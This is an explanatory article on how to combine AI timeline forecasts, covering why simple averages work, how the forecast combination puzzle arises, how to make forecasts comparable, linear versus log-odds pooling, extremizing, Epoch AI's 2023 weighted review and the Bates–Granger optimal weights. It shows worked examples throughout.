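# Weighting AI timeline forecasts by past accuracy: does it help when the forecasters are few and share information?

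## Why forecasts are combined, and what is in doubt for AI timelines

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. A forecaster might put the chance at 25% by 2030, 50% by 2038 and 75% by 2055, leaving the rest for later dates or never. People ask most often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though almost every forecaster defines it slightly differently. These forecasts come from many sources and can disagree by decades. Anyone planning around them would rather have one set of probabilities than a dozen, so they must decide how much each forecast should count.

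Economists and statisticians have tried for more than fifty years to improve combined forecasts by giving more weight to forecasters who have been right before. They have worked mostly on quantities such as output and inflation, and have found a plain average surprisingly hard to beat. Whether such weighting works better or worse for AI timelines depends on who the forecasters are and what they have been right about.

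### Who makes the forecasts

Surveys draw the most respondents. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers who had published AI papers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. The respondents know the technology first-hand, but a specialist in one kind of algorithm may not be good at judging trends across the whole field. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives this as a reason not to rely on their exact numbers.

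Panels are smaller, and their organisers choose the members. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together subject experts and superforecasters, who were selected for their unusually accurate forecasts of near-term political and economic events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of deliberation. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025.

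Anyone can enter a forecast on a forecasting platform, and the site combines the entries. Metaculus has two AGI questions with different criteria, each with at least 1,800 forecasters, and in July 2026 their medians were about three years apart. Manifold combines forecasts through a market, where traders bet on the outcome.

Some researchers build explicit models instead. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report projects when the computation available for AI will match estimates of what the human brain uses. Tom Davidson extended this approach with a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A simpler method is to extrapolate a trend. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take humans and tracks the task length at which AI agents succeed 50% of the time. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. To turn such a trend into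 a timeline forecast, somebody has to decide how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as AGI.

Lastly, individual company heads, researchers and essayists give their own dates. They often name a single year or a loose range without probabilities, so someone else has to guess the distribution before combining it with other forecasts.

### Why an average beats the typical forecaster

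The error of a forecast is the forecast minus what happened. In 2022 surveyed AI researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. By the reckoning of 80,000 Hours it could do so by 2024 at the latest, so the error was at least three years on the late side. A forecaster's bias is the average of such errors over many questions, and the variance is how widely the errors scatter around that average. The square of the bias plus the variance gives the mean squared error, the usual single measure of inaccuracy. (A full timeline forecast is a distribution, and scoring one takes more than a subtraction, but single dates are enough to show why averaging works.)

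Suppose two forecasters predict the date of an event that happens in 2040. One says 2036 and the other says 2046, so their errors are −4 and +6 years. The average of the two dates is 2041, which is off by 1 year. The forecasters' squared errors are 16 and 36, an average of 26, while the squared error of the average forecast is 1.

If the first forecaster instead says 2044, the individual squared errors are still 16 and 36, but both forecasts are late. The average date is 2045, and its squared error is 25, which is just below the mean of the individual squared errors, 26, but well above the better forecaster's 16. The squared error of a two-forecast average always equals the mean of the two squared errors minus the square of half the gap between the forecasts. The average's squared error is therefore never larger than that mean, and the whole gain comes from the forecasters' disagreement.

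Over many questions, the error of two forecasters' average depends on the correlation between their errors, meaning whether one tends to be late when the other is. Suppose both have no bias and an error variance of 16, which means a typical error of four years. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, the average has an error variance of 16 × (1 + *r*) / 2.

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Typical error (years) |
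|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 16 | 4.0 |

Adding a second forecaster cuts the typical error by more than a year if the two forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, but by only about five weeks if the correlation is 0.9. Averaging also cancels opposite biases, but a bias that both forecasters share remains in full.

Averaging can improve accuracy even when there are only a few forecasters. *Averages of Forecasts* (Makridakis and Winkler, 1983) found that a simple average becomes more accurate, and its accuracy less variable, as more forecasting methods are included. But *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of some two hundred works, cites one study in which the first two or three forecasts produced most of the improvement. It cites another that recommended consulting between 6 and 20 forecasters, and more of them when they differed more.

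### Equal weights, performance weights and a puzzle

Every average so far used equal weights, in which each forecast counts the same. Performance weights depend on how accurate each forecaster has been on resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcome is known. They can help when forecasters differ in skill. Suppose two forecasters have error variances of 4 and 16, with no bias and no correlation between their errors. Equal weights give a combined error variance of 5, which is worse than using the better forecaster alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2, in inverse proportion to the variances, reduce it to 3.2. But if a misleading record gives the worse forecaster the 0.8 weight, the combined variance rises to 10.4.

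Researchers have long tried to calculate good weights for combining forecasts, and have long found it difficult. According to Clemen, Laplace derived a formula for combining two estimates in 1818 but concluded that it was unusable without knowing how the errors were distributed. At an ox-weighing competition in 1906, Francis Galton noticed that the unweighted average of 787 guesses came remarkably close to the animal's actual weight. The modern literature begins in 1969, when Bates and Granger worked out the weights that minimise the error variance of a combined pair of forecasts. Newbold and Granger applied the method to larger sets in 1974 and found that weights relying on estimated correlations performed poorly. In a later forecasting competition on 1,001 economic series, organised by Spyros Makridakis, the organisers tried two ways of combining forecasts, and the simple average did better.

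By 1989 this had happened often enough for Clemen to list it as an open problem. In many studies the simple average had come out best or almost best, and nobody could say quite why, or when some other method should be expected to win. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, sharpened the problem and gave it its name, the forecast combination puzzle. They used quarterly data for 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable, and on average they lost to a benchmark that used only the past values of output growth itself. Combinations often beat that benchmark. One would expect the best combinations to be those that moved weight quickly towards whichever predictor had been doing well, but the most successful ones, the mean among them, responded least to recent performance. Stock and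 Watson found this hard to square with the standard theory, which assumes that the process being forecast keeps the same statistical character over time. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of the half-century since Bates and Granger, still treat the puzzle as live: simple averages often beat elaborate weights that ought to be superior given enough data. (One leading explanation, due to Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, is the error that creeps in when people estimate weights from a limited record.)

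The puzzle has exceptions. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested five ways of estimating weights for a set of forecasting methods, and two of them beat the unweighted average of those methods. Clemen's bibliography also lists a 1985 study of the Blue Chip panel of economic forecasters in which weights updated with each new outcome did better than both the mean and the median. Weighting by past performance can therefore improve accuracy, and a general tendency is not enough reason to rule it out for AI. However, the researchers in these studies had long runs of outcomes from which to estimate their weights.

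### What makes AI timelines a hard case

Stock and Watson had around 160 quarters of data for each country, but there is no equivalent data for the arrival of AGI. AGI has not arrived under the definitions that forecasters use, so nobody can score a forecast of its date against the actual date.

Recent claims that AGI has arrived do not settle who forecast well. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". Neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and there is no generally accepted empirical test to apply instead. A forecasting question resolves when the world meets criteria written beforehand.

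Some old predictions have already failed because their dates passed, but these failures are limited evidence of who forecasts well. Until AGI arrives, whoever said "late" or "never" will automatically have the best record, so we cannot separate good judgement from plain caution. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past AI timeline predictions in which the experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

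Forecasters do have a record on smaller questions, such as whether an AI will pass a given score on a given test by a given year, and performance weights for AI timelines would have to come from that record. This requires skill at short-term, sharply defined questions to carry over to a long-term, vaguely defined one, and Sarma and colleagues warn that it may not. They also see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the subject, relative to superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting. Anyone combining a survey with a superforecaster panel would most want help with that choice.

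Comparable forecasts are also scarce. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year gap is a reason not to average forecasts merely because they share the label "AGI". There are few independent models, and each is typically the work of a single team or person. Some forecasts are also out of date. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave their dates before the release of ChatGPT, after which many people shortened theirs. Only a handful of forecasts remain after excluding those that predict different events and those that their own makers would no longer defend.

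The few people who forecast AI timelines draw on much the same evidence. Wang and colleagues explain that the forecasts in a combination should ideally fall on opposite sides of the truth, so that their errors cancel. This seldom happens in practice, because forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods. When the overlap is very large, combining is unlikely to improve accuracy. AI forecasters can all see the same test results and figures on computing power, and they can read one another's work. Sometimes the same person contributes to more than one forecast. Eli Lifland helped to lead Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters that published an AGI estimate, and also worked on the timeline forecast for the AI 2027 scenario. Entering both forecasts as separate votes counts some of Lifland's judgement twice.

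The significance of agreement among such forecasters is open to dispute. Surveys, platforms and models have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. Sarma and colleagues call these methods independent and take their consistency as a stronger signal than any one method could give. But they also note in the same review that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. This weakens their argument from consistency. If everyone revised their dates after seeing ChatGPT, the shared movement partly reflects one piece of evidence counted several times. And if all the forecasts are ten years too early, any weighted average of them will also be ten years too early.

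Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers examine the views behind the forecasts instead of averaging the forecasts as independent data points. These views are that present methods will reach AGI with more computing power, that AGI will take new ideas, and that the economy will change slowly whatever AI can do. This approach is useful for understanding the disagreement, but it doesn't settle how to weight the views. A planner who divides a budget among those scenarios has given them weights, even if the weights aren't written down. 80,000 Hours' reviewer similarly puts "some weight on all the groups" without saying how much.

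The question is whether weighting forecasters by past accuracy would make a combined AI timeline forecast more accurate than weighting them equally, when the forecasters are few, their resolved questions are about other subjects, and they share much of their information. Answering it first requires forecasts of the same event and a rule for averaging them, then track records and a formula that turns past errors into weights. The next step is to assess whether the records are long enough to support those weights and how much independent information the forecasters hold between them. Experience with other small groups provides a check on the reasoning, which can be applied to the forecasts available in 2026.

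## Making the forecasts comparable and choosing how to average them

Published AI timeline forecasts rarely describe exactly the same event or take the same form, so a good deal of the work is making them comparable before choosing weights.

### One event, one date, one set of conditions

The survey medians of 2047 and 2116 come from two questions that ought to have almost the same answer. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later. Yet respondents put it more than sixty years later, both in this survey and in those of 2016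 and 2022. Nobody knows why, but Grace and colleagues point out that people answered the occupations question after considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats these as two wordings of one question and pools the answers, giving each wording the same total weight. The pooled forecast is 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling is defensible for a survey, where the same population answered both versions and the gap looks like an effect of wording. But if two definitions describe events that could come decades apart, their average doesn't forecast either one. It is safer to define one event and check each forecast against it. If any AI that meets definition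 A must also meet definition B, a forecast of A gives a minimum probability for B by the same year, even though it doesn't belong in the average.

Older forecasts also need adjusting for the years that have passed without AGI. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability a forecaster gives to AGI by year *t*. If AGI has not arrived by year *s*, the probability of AGI by a later year *t* becomes [*F*(*t*) − *F*(*s*)] / [1 − *F*(*s*)]. For example, a forecast of 10% by 2024 and 60% by 2050 becomes 56% by 2050 once 2024 has passed without AGI. This corrects only for elapsed time. News can easily raise the probability instead. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, for example, the median date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier. Rescaling an old forecast may therefore take it further from what the forecaster would say today, so a published update is always preferable.

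Some forecasts are conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents asked about tasks to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but didn't include this condition in the question about occupations. To compare a conditional forecast with an unconditional one, the person combining them has to estimate how likely the condition is to hold. Suppose a forecast gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2047 provided nothing disrupts science, and the person combining the forecasts thinks there is a 10% chance of a disruption that rules out AGI before then. The unconditional probability is then 45%.

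A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI never arrives has a cumulative probability curve that levels off at 70%. Stretching that curve to reach 100% would hide the forecaster's scepticism and make their dates look fairly ordinary. The easiest way to treat all forecasters alike is to compare their probabilities that AGI arrives by fixed years, such as 2030, 2050 and 2100, because "never" and "after 2100" then count in the same way.

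The form of the question also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents three probabilities and asked for the years, and the other half three years and asked for the probabilities. The 50% date for machines doing every task was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues didn't know which form produced more accurate answers, so they weighted the two equally. Two sources that ask the question differently might disagree by that much even if their forecasters agreed completely.

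### Turning a few quoted points into a curve

Most forecasters quote two or three points, and often for different years. To read off everyone's probability for 2050, the person combining the forecasts has to draw a curve through each set of points. The usual choice is the gamma distribution, a family of curves for waiting times. It has two parameters, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, and the probability that the event happens within *x* years is

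*F*(*x*) = (1 / Γ(*k*)) ∫ *u*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from 0 to *x*/*θ*.

Γ(*k*) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. For each respondent, Grace and colleagues chose the *k* and *θ* that brought the curve closest to that person's three points, and then they averaged the curves.

A curve with two parameters can pass exactly through two points, but usually not through three. Adamczewski checked the survey fits and found that the worst ones matched two of a respondent's points and missed the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This happened partly because the earlier analysts minimised the squared difference between probabilities, which gives little weight to an error such as 99% instead of 90%, even though that error multiplies the odds by eleven. Adamczewski recommends minimising the log loss, −Σ [*p*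 log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)], where *p* is the probability the respondent stated and *q* is the curve's value at the same point. This removed the worst misses but hardly changed the survey's average. Using more flexible curves that pass through all three points hardly changed it either.

A few bad fits matter little in a survey with many respondents, such as the 1,714 who answered the tasks question, but they can distort a combination of ten forecasts. In a 2023 review of timeline forecasts, Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, included one by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He had written that the chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to the later two points and ignored the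 earliest. The curve reached 10% by 2024 and 24% by 2030. That is consistent with "more than 10% by 2036", but it is hard to believe that Karnofsky meant it. Epoch AI warned readers that the fit would miss important parts of his beliefs.

Curve fitting can work reasonably well. When David Atkinson fitted gamma curves to the individual forecasts of Samotsvety's members and combined them, the result was close to the group's own published aggregate. Still, it makes sense to use quoted probabilities where they exist and fitted curves only to fill the gaps. Every gamma curve also approaches 100% over time, so if a forecaster gives a probability *q* to "never", the curve has to be multiplied by 1 − *q*.

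### Four ways to average curves

Let *F*ᵢ(*t*) be forecaster *i*'s curve and *w*ᵢ that forecaster's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities at each date:

*F*(*t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *F*ᵢ(*t*).

The geometric mean of odds uses the odds *p* / (1 − *p*) instead of the probability *p*. It averages their logarithms and converts the result back into a probability:

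log [*F*(*t*) / (1 − *F*(*t*))] = Σ *w*ᵢ log [*F*ᵢ(*t*) / (1 − *F*ᵢ(*t*))].

Quantile averaging works sideways. It takes the year *t*ᵢ(*p*) in which each forecaster's curve reaches a probability *p*, such as 50%, and averages the years:

*t*(*p*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *t*ᵢ(*p*).

The median takes the middle curve at each date. With an odd number of forecasts, taking the middle probability for a given year gives the same result as taking the middle year for a given probability.

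These rules can produce very different spreads. Suppose two forecasters get equal weight and both have logistic (S-shaped) curves. One gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2050, and the other has the same curve shifted twenty years later.

| | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier forecaster | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
| Later forecaster | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 |
| Linear pool | 2034 | 2050 | 2066 |
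| Geometric mean of odds | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |
| Quantile averaging | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |

The linear pool has a range of 32 years, against 20 for either forecaster, because it adds their disagreement to the uncertainty each already has. Its variance is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their mean dates. Quantile averaging keeps the original width and moves the curve to the middle. The geometric mean of odds gives the same result here because the two logistic curves have the same width, but in general it differs from quantile averaging. All three methods give a median of 2050, but the linear pool gives a 26% chance of AGI by 2040, while the other two give 10%. That difference would matter more than the median to a planner worried about short timelines.

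The rules differ more when probabilities are very small or very large. In an example of Adamczewski's, one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, so the linear pool gives 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the linear pool falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the second forecaster knows something and a weakness if they are merely overconfident. A single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other forecasters think. Many respondents to the survey answered 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski could not use the rule there without first replacing those answers with less extreme ones, and the result depended heavily on the replacement values.

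Quantile averaging handles very late dates badly, because a single forecast of "in a million years" can pull the average far past 2040 even if everyone else says 2040. In Adamczewski's tables, respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 10% chance of machines doing every occupation gave a median answer of 40 years and a mean of about 508,000. A forecaster who gives "never" more than a 10% chance has no 90% date to average.

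The median avoids both problems, and Adamczewski uses it for the survey, though with very low confidence that it improves on the mean. For single-number forecasts, Wang and colleagues cite studies that favour the mean, studies that favour the median and one that found no significant difference. With only five forecasts, the median at any date is one forecaster's number, and it can jump when a single forecast is added or removed.

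### Why averages are underconfident, and what extremizing does

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which they give a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any linear pool (weighted average) that gives weight to two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. The pool is underconfident, because its probabilities are too close to the rate at which such events happen in general.

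*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an example in which averaging leaves the forecast too close to the experts' shared starting point. A coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip and then forecast the next one. An expert who has seen heads should say 2/3. If both have seen heads, their average is 2/3, but someone who knew both results should say 3/4. Each expert started from 1/2 and moved only part of the way because each had only part of the evidence, so the average counts that starting point twice.

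*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula that removes the double counting. For the coin, the formula is 0.75 × (2/3 + 2/3) − 0.5 × 1/2 = 3/4. The weights on the experts add up to 1.5, and the weight of −0.5 on the starting point brings the total to 1.

For full curves the problem grows with disagreement. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that for a large family of scoring rules, disagreement widens a linear pool's curve and, as with averages of single dates, makes the pool more accurate than its average member. Suppose two forecasters each have a typical error of ten years (a variance of 100), both know it, and their dates typically differ by ten years. The pool's curve has a variance of 125, which implies a typical error of about 11 years. But the mean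 squared error of the average date is 75, a typical error of less than 9 years. Quantile averaging produces a narrower curve, which shrinks this gap, but Krüger proves that it doesn't give calibrated forecasts either.

All this assumes that the individual forecasters are right about their own uncertainty. If their curves are too narrow, the extra width of the linear pool is a benefit. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, suggest that this partly explains why the linear pool works well in practice. Nobody can yet check whether AI forecasters' curves are too narrow.

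The standard remedy for underconfidence is extremizing, which means moving the combined forecast further from the starting point. A common method raises the combined odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 1.5 (chosen only for illustration) changes a curve with a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 88% by 2100 to one with 16%, 60% and 95%. This lowers the chance of AGI in the next few years and raises the chance by the end of the century.

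That recipe treats 50% as the starting point, which is often wrong. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) considers a place where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so extremizing should raise the 30%, but starting from 50% would lower it. A 50% starting point makes no sense for AI timelines, because someone who began with 50% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 50% by 2100 would be certain that AGI won't arrive between 2030 and 2100. Extremizing a timeline properly requires a prior probability for each date, and people disagree about those priors as much as they do about the forecasts. Extremizing should raise a forecast of 57% by 2050 if the prior was 11%, but lower it if the prior was 70%.

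Shared information further weakens the case for extremizing. If the two experts had watched the same flip of the coin, 2/3 would have been the right answer and extremizing would have made it worse. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) concludes from this contrast that one should extremize more when the experts' information overlaps less. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that with enough shared information, the best combination can be *less* extreme than the average. AI forecasters share so much of their evidence that extremizing is a poor default for them.

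More flexible corrections use data to set the size of the adjustment. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes one for forecasts of when an event will happen, which is the form an AI timeline takes. It passes the linear pool through a further curve (the beta distribution), whose two parameters can sharpen or widen the pool. If both parameters equal 1, the linear pool is unchanged. Meteorologists can estimate the parameters from past events, but AGI has never arrived, so the parameters can't be estimated this way for AI timelines.

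### How much the weights mattered in Epoch AI's 2023 review

Epoch AI's review shows how these choices affect real forecasts. Its numbers are long out of date, but Epoch AI published every input, including the weights that each of eight staff members gave to each forecast. It divided the forecasts into five based on explicit models and five based on judgement.

The models other than Cotra's Biological Anchors used quite different methods. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model treats the history of AI research as a series of failed attempts and estimates the chance that the next one succeeds. Another combines a count of past discoveries with a guess at how many more AI needs. A third estimates when computers could simulate a scanned human brain, and the last is based on how often the world economy has shifted to a much faster mode of growth. The judgement-based forecasts came from the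 2022 survey of AI researchers, Metaculus, Samotsvety, and Cotra and Karnofsky personally.

| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median year | Average weight | Range of the eight weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Models* | | | | |
| Biological Anchors | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Discoveries | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |
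| Economic growth shifts | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| *Judgement* | | | | |
| 2022 survey | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 |
| Cotra | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 |

The weights measure trust. For each model, staff members stated how likely they thought it was that its assumptions and method were essentially right. For each judgement forecast, they stated how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated on this problem. Nobody computed a weight from past errors. (The printed averages for Biological Anchors and for growth shifts differ a little from the means of the eight printed weights, which are 0.52 and 0.14. Using those instead would raise the models' combined probability for 2050 by less than one percentage point.)

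Epoch AI used a linear pool for the models and got a median of 2089. It used the geometric mean of odds for the judgement forecasts and got 2045. It treated the two groups differently because each model starts from its own assumptions. If exactly one set of assumptions is right, the overall probability of AGI is the average of its probability under each set, weighted by how likely that set is to be right, which is a linear pool. The judgement forecasts were already meant to take everything into account, including in some cases the models, so Epoch AI used the rule it considered best practice for combining experts' forecasts.

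The argument for the models doesn't quite fit these five, because their assumptions don't exclude one another and all of them could be wrong. The brain emulation model also forecasts a different event. As Epoch AI notes, transformative AI could arrive without anyone emulating a brain, so that model at best indicates how late AI might come if other methods fail or turn out very slow. Samotsvety forecast when an AI could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which it has to be indistinguishable from a very capable human in conversation. Epoch AI acknowledged these differences and asked readers to treat the aggregates with caution.

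The table is enough to work out what would have happened with equal weights, or with the other pooling rule. These are the combined probabilities for 2050:

| | Equal weights | Staff weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models, linear pool | 20% | 29% |
| Models, geometric mean of odds | 16% | 24% |
| Judgement, linear pool | 53% | 57% |
| Judgement, geometric mean of odds | 53% | 57% |

Epoch AI's own figure for the models is 27% rather than 29% because it pooled fitted gamma curves instead of the quoted probabilities. The fitting makes a larger relative difference for 2030, where Epoch AI's pool gives 8% and the same weights applied to the quoted probabilities give 6%.

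The staff weights raised the models' probability by 8 or 9 percentage points and the judgement forecasts' by 4. Changing the pooling rule moved the models' probability by 4 or 5 points and the judgement forecasts' by almost nothing. Both effects were larger for the models because the models disagreed more. In the linear pool, replacing equal weights changes the result by the sum of each forecast's change in weight times its difference from the simple average, so the weights have no effect if all the forecasts are the same. Biological Anchors gained 0.30 in weight and was 27 points above the average of the five models, which accounts for about 8 of the 9 points.

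The staff disagreed widely about the weights within both groups, but this also affected the models' average much more than that of the judgement forecasts. One person gave Biological Anchors a weight of 0.14 and another gave it 0.83, while the weights for Cotra's personal forecast ranged from 0.05 to 0.47. Applying each person's weights separately gives a probability between 16% and 41% by 2050 for the models. For the judgement forecasts, the eight sets of weights give between 54% and 59%.

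Epoch AI concluded that the combined timelines were sensitive to the weights, and even more sensitive to the pooling rule. This is true of the models' dates, but it looks wrong for the probabilities in the table, which changed more with the weights. With equal weights, the linear pool of the models reaches only 44% by 2100, so its median is after 2100. Averaging the models' median years instead gives 2263 if "after 2100" is counted as 2100 and "after 3000" as 3000, so the true average must be later. It is this late mostly because one model's median is more than a thousand years away. For the judgement forecasts, the average of the median years is 2048 with equal weights and 2045 with the staff weights. Epoch AI also got 2045 from the geometric mean of odds.

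Anyone combining forecasts as scattered as these models' should therefore publish the results under more than one averaging rule and more than one set of weights, since a single median would hide most of the effect of those choices. Better weights would also have helped most with the models. But the only forecasters whose track records Epoch AI mentions are Metaculus and Samotsvety, and both are in the group where the weights made little difference.

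## Turning past errors into weights

Weighting forecasts by track record instead of by the Epoch AI staff's judgement requires a formula that converts past errors into weights. Most such formulas derive from one that Bates and Granger published in 1969.

### The best weights for two forecasters

In 1963 the statistician George Barnard compared two methods of forecasting how many passenger miles the world's airlines would fly each month. One was exponential smoothing, an average of past values in which recent months count most. The other was the new Box–Jenkins method, which was more accurate. But Clements (2017) recounts in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* that a simple average of the two had a smaller error variance than either. In *Invited Review*, a retrospective first published in 1989, Granger (2001) recalls that the obvious next step was to ask whether unequal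 weights would do even better.

Bates and Granger weighted the airline forecasts using several calculations based on each method's past errors, and concluded that a weighted combination could have a lower mean squared error than either original. They reasoned that the forecast people discard nearly always contains some independent information, because it uses different data or assumes a different relationship between the variables.

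The derivation is short. Suppose two forecasters have no bias, error variances σ₁² and σ₂², and a correlation of ρ between their errors. Give the first forecaster a weight of *w* and the second 1 − *w*. Making the weights add up to 1 keeps the combination free of bias. Its error variance is

*V*(*w*) = *w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ₁σ₂.

As *w* changes, *V* traces a U-shaped curve. At the bottom its slope is zero, so

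*w*σ₁² − (1 − *w*)σ₂² + (1 − 2*w*)ρσ₁σ₂ = 0,

and solving for *w* gives the optimal weight:

*w*\* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

With this weight, the combination's variance is σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂), which is never larger than the better forecaster's variance. If the two forecasters are equally accurate, *w*\* is one half regardless of the correlation.

Now let the error variances be 1 and 2. If the errors are uncorrelated, the optimal weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If the correlation is 0.9, they are about 1.6 and −0.6.

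| Error variance of the combination | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.667 | 1.23 |
| Better forecaster alone | 1 | 1 |
| Optimal weights | 0.667 | 0.84 |

The optimal weights are only slightly better than equal weights when the forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, but much better when the errors are highly correlated. In that case, equal weights and the more cautious weights of 2/3 and 1/3 both do worse than the better forecaster alone.

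For *N* forecasters, the variances and covariances go into a square table, the covariance matrix Σ. (The covariance of two forecasters' errors is ρσ₁σ₂.) The optimal weights are

**w**\* = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The numerator adds up each row of the inverse matrix, and the denominator scales the results so that they add up to 1. The matrix has *N*(*N* + 1)/2 different entries, which makes 3 for two forecasters and 55 for ten. Nobody knows the true entries, so users have to estimate them from questions that all the forecasters answered. Clemen and Winkler (1986) warn that the estimates can be quite unstable without a large data set, especially when the correlations are high.

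### Why a weight can be negative

The worse forecaster's weight becomes negative when the correlation between the two forecasters' errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, here 1/√2, or about 0.71. The two then tend to miss on the same side, and the worse one tends to miss by more, so the gap between their forecasts is some evidence of which way the better forecaster is wrong. If the better forecaster says 2040 and the worse says 2050, weights of 1.6 and −0.6 give 2034, which is earlier than either forecast. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) describe this in *Too similar to combine?* as starting from the better forecast and moving away from the worse one. This doesn't work if the worse forecaster copied the better one and added random noise, because the gap is then only noise and the optimal weight on the copy is zero.

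Practitioners distrust negative weights because small errors in the inputs change them so much. In the example, the worse forecaster's weight would be −0.18 with an estimated correlation of 0.8, and −1.10 with an estimate of 0.95. If the two variance estimates were swapped because of a misleading track record, the better forecaster would get a weight of −0.6, and the combined forecast's true variance would be 3.04, more than twice the variance with equal weights. Radchenko and colleagues find that the weights are least stable when the forecasters are almost equally accurate and almost perfectly correlated.

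Professional forecasters often make errors of similar size and in the same direction. *On Why Averaging Beats Optimal Linear Weights* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) examined pairs of American forecasters who had predicted economic growth for at least 40 of the same quarters. Every pair had positively correlated errors, most of the correlations were high, and the two error variances were usually similar.

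Negative weights can also produce impossible probabilities in a linear pool. If the better forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance by 2030 and the worse gives it 30%, weights of 1.6 and −0.6 result in a pooled probability of −10%.

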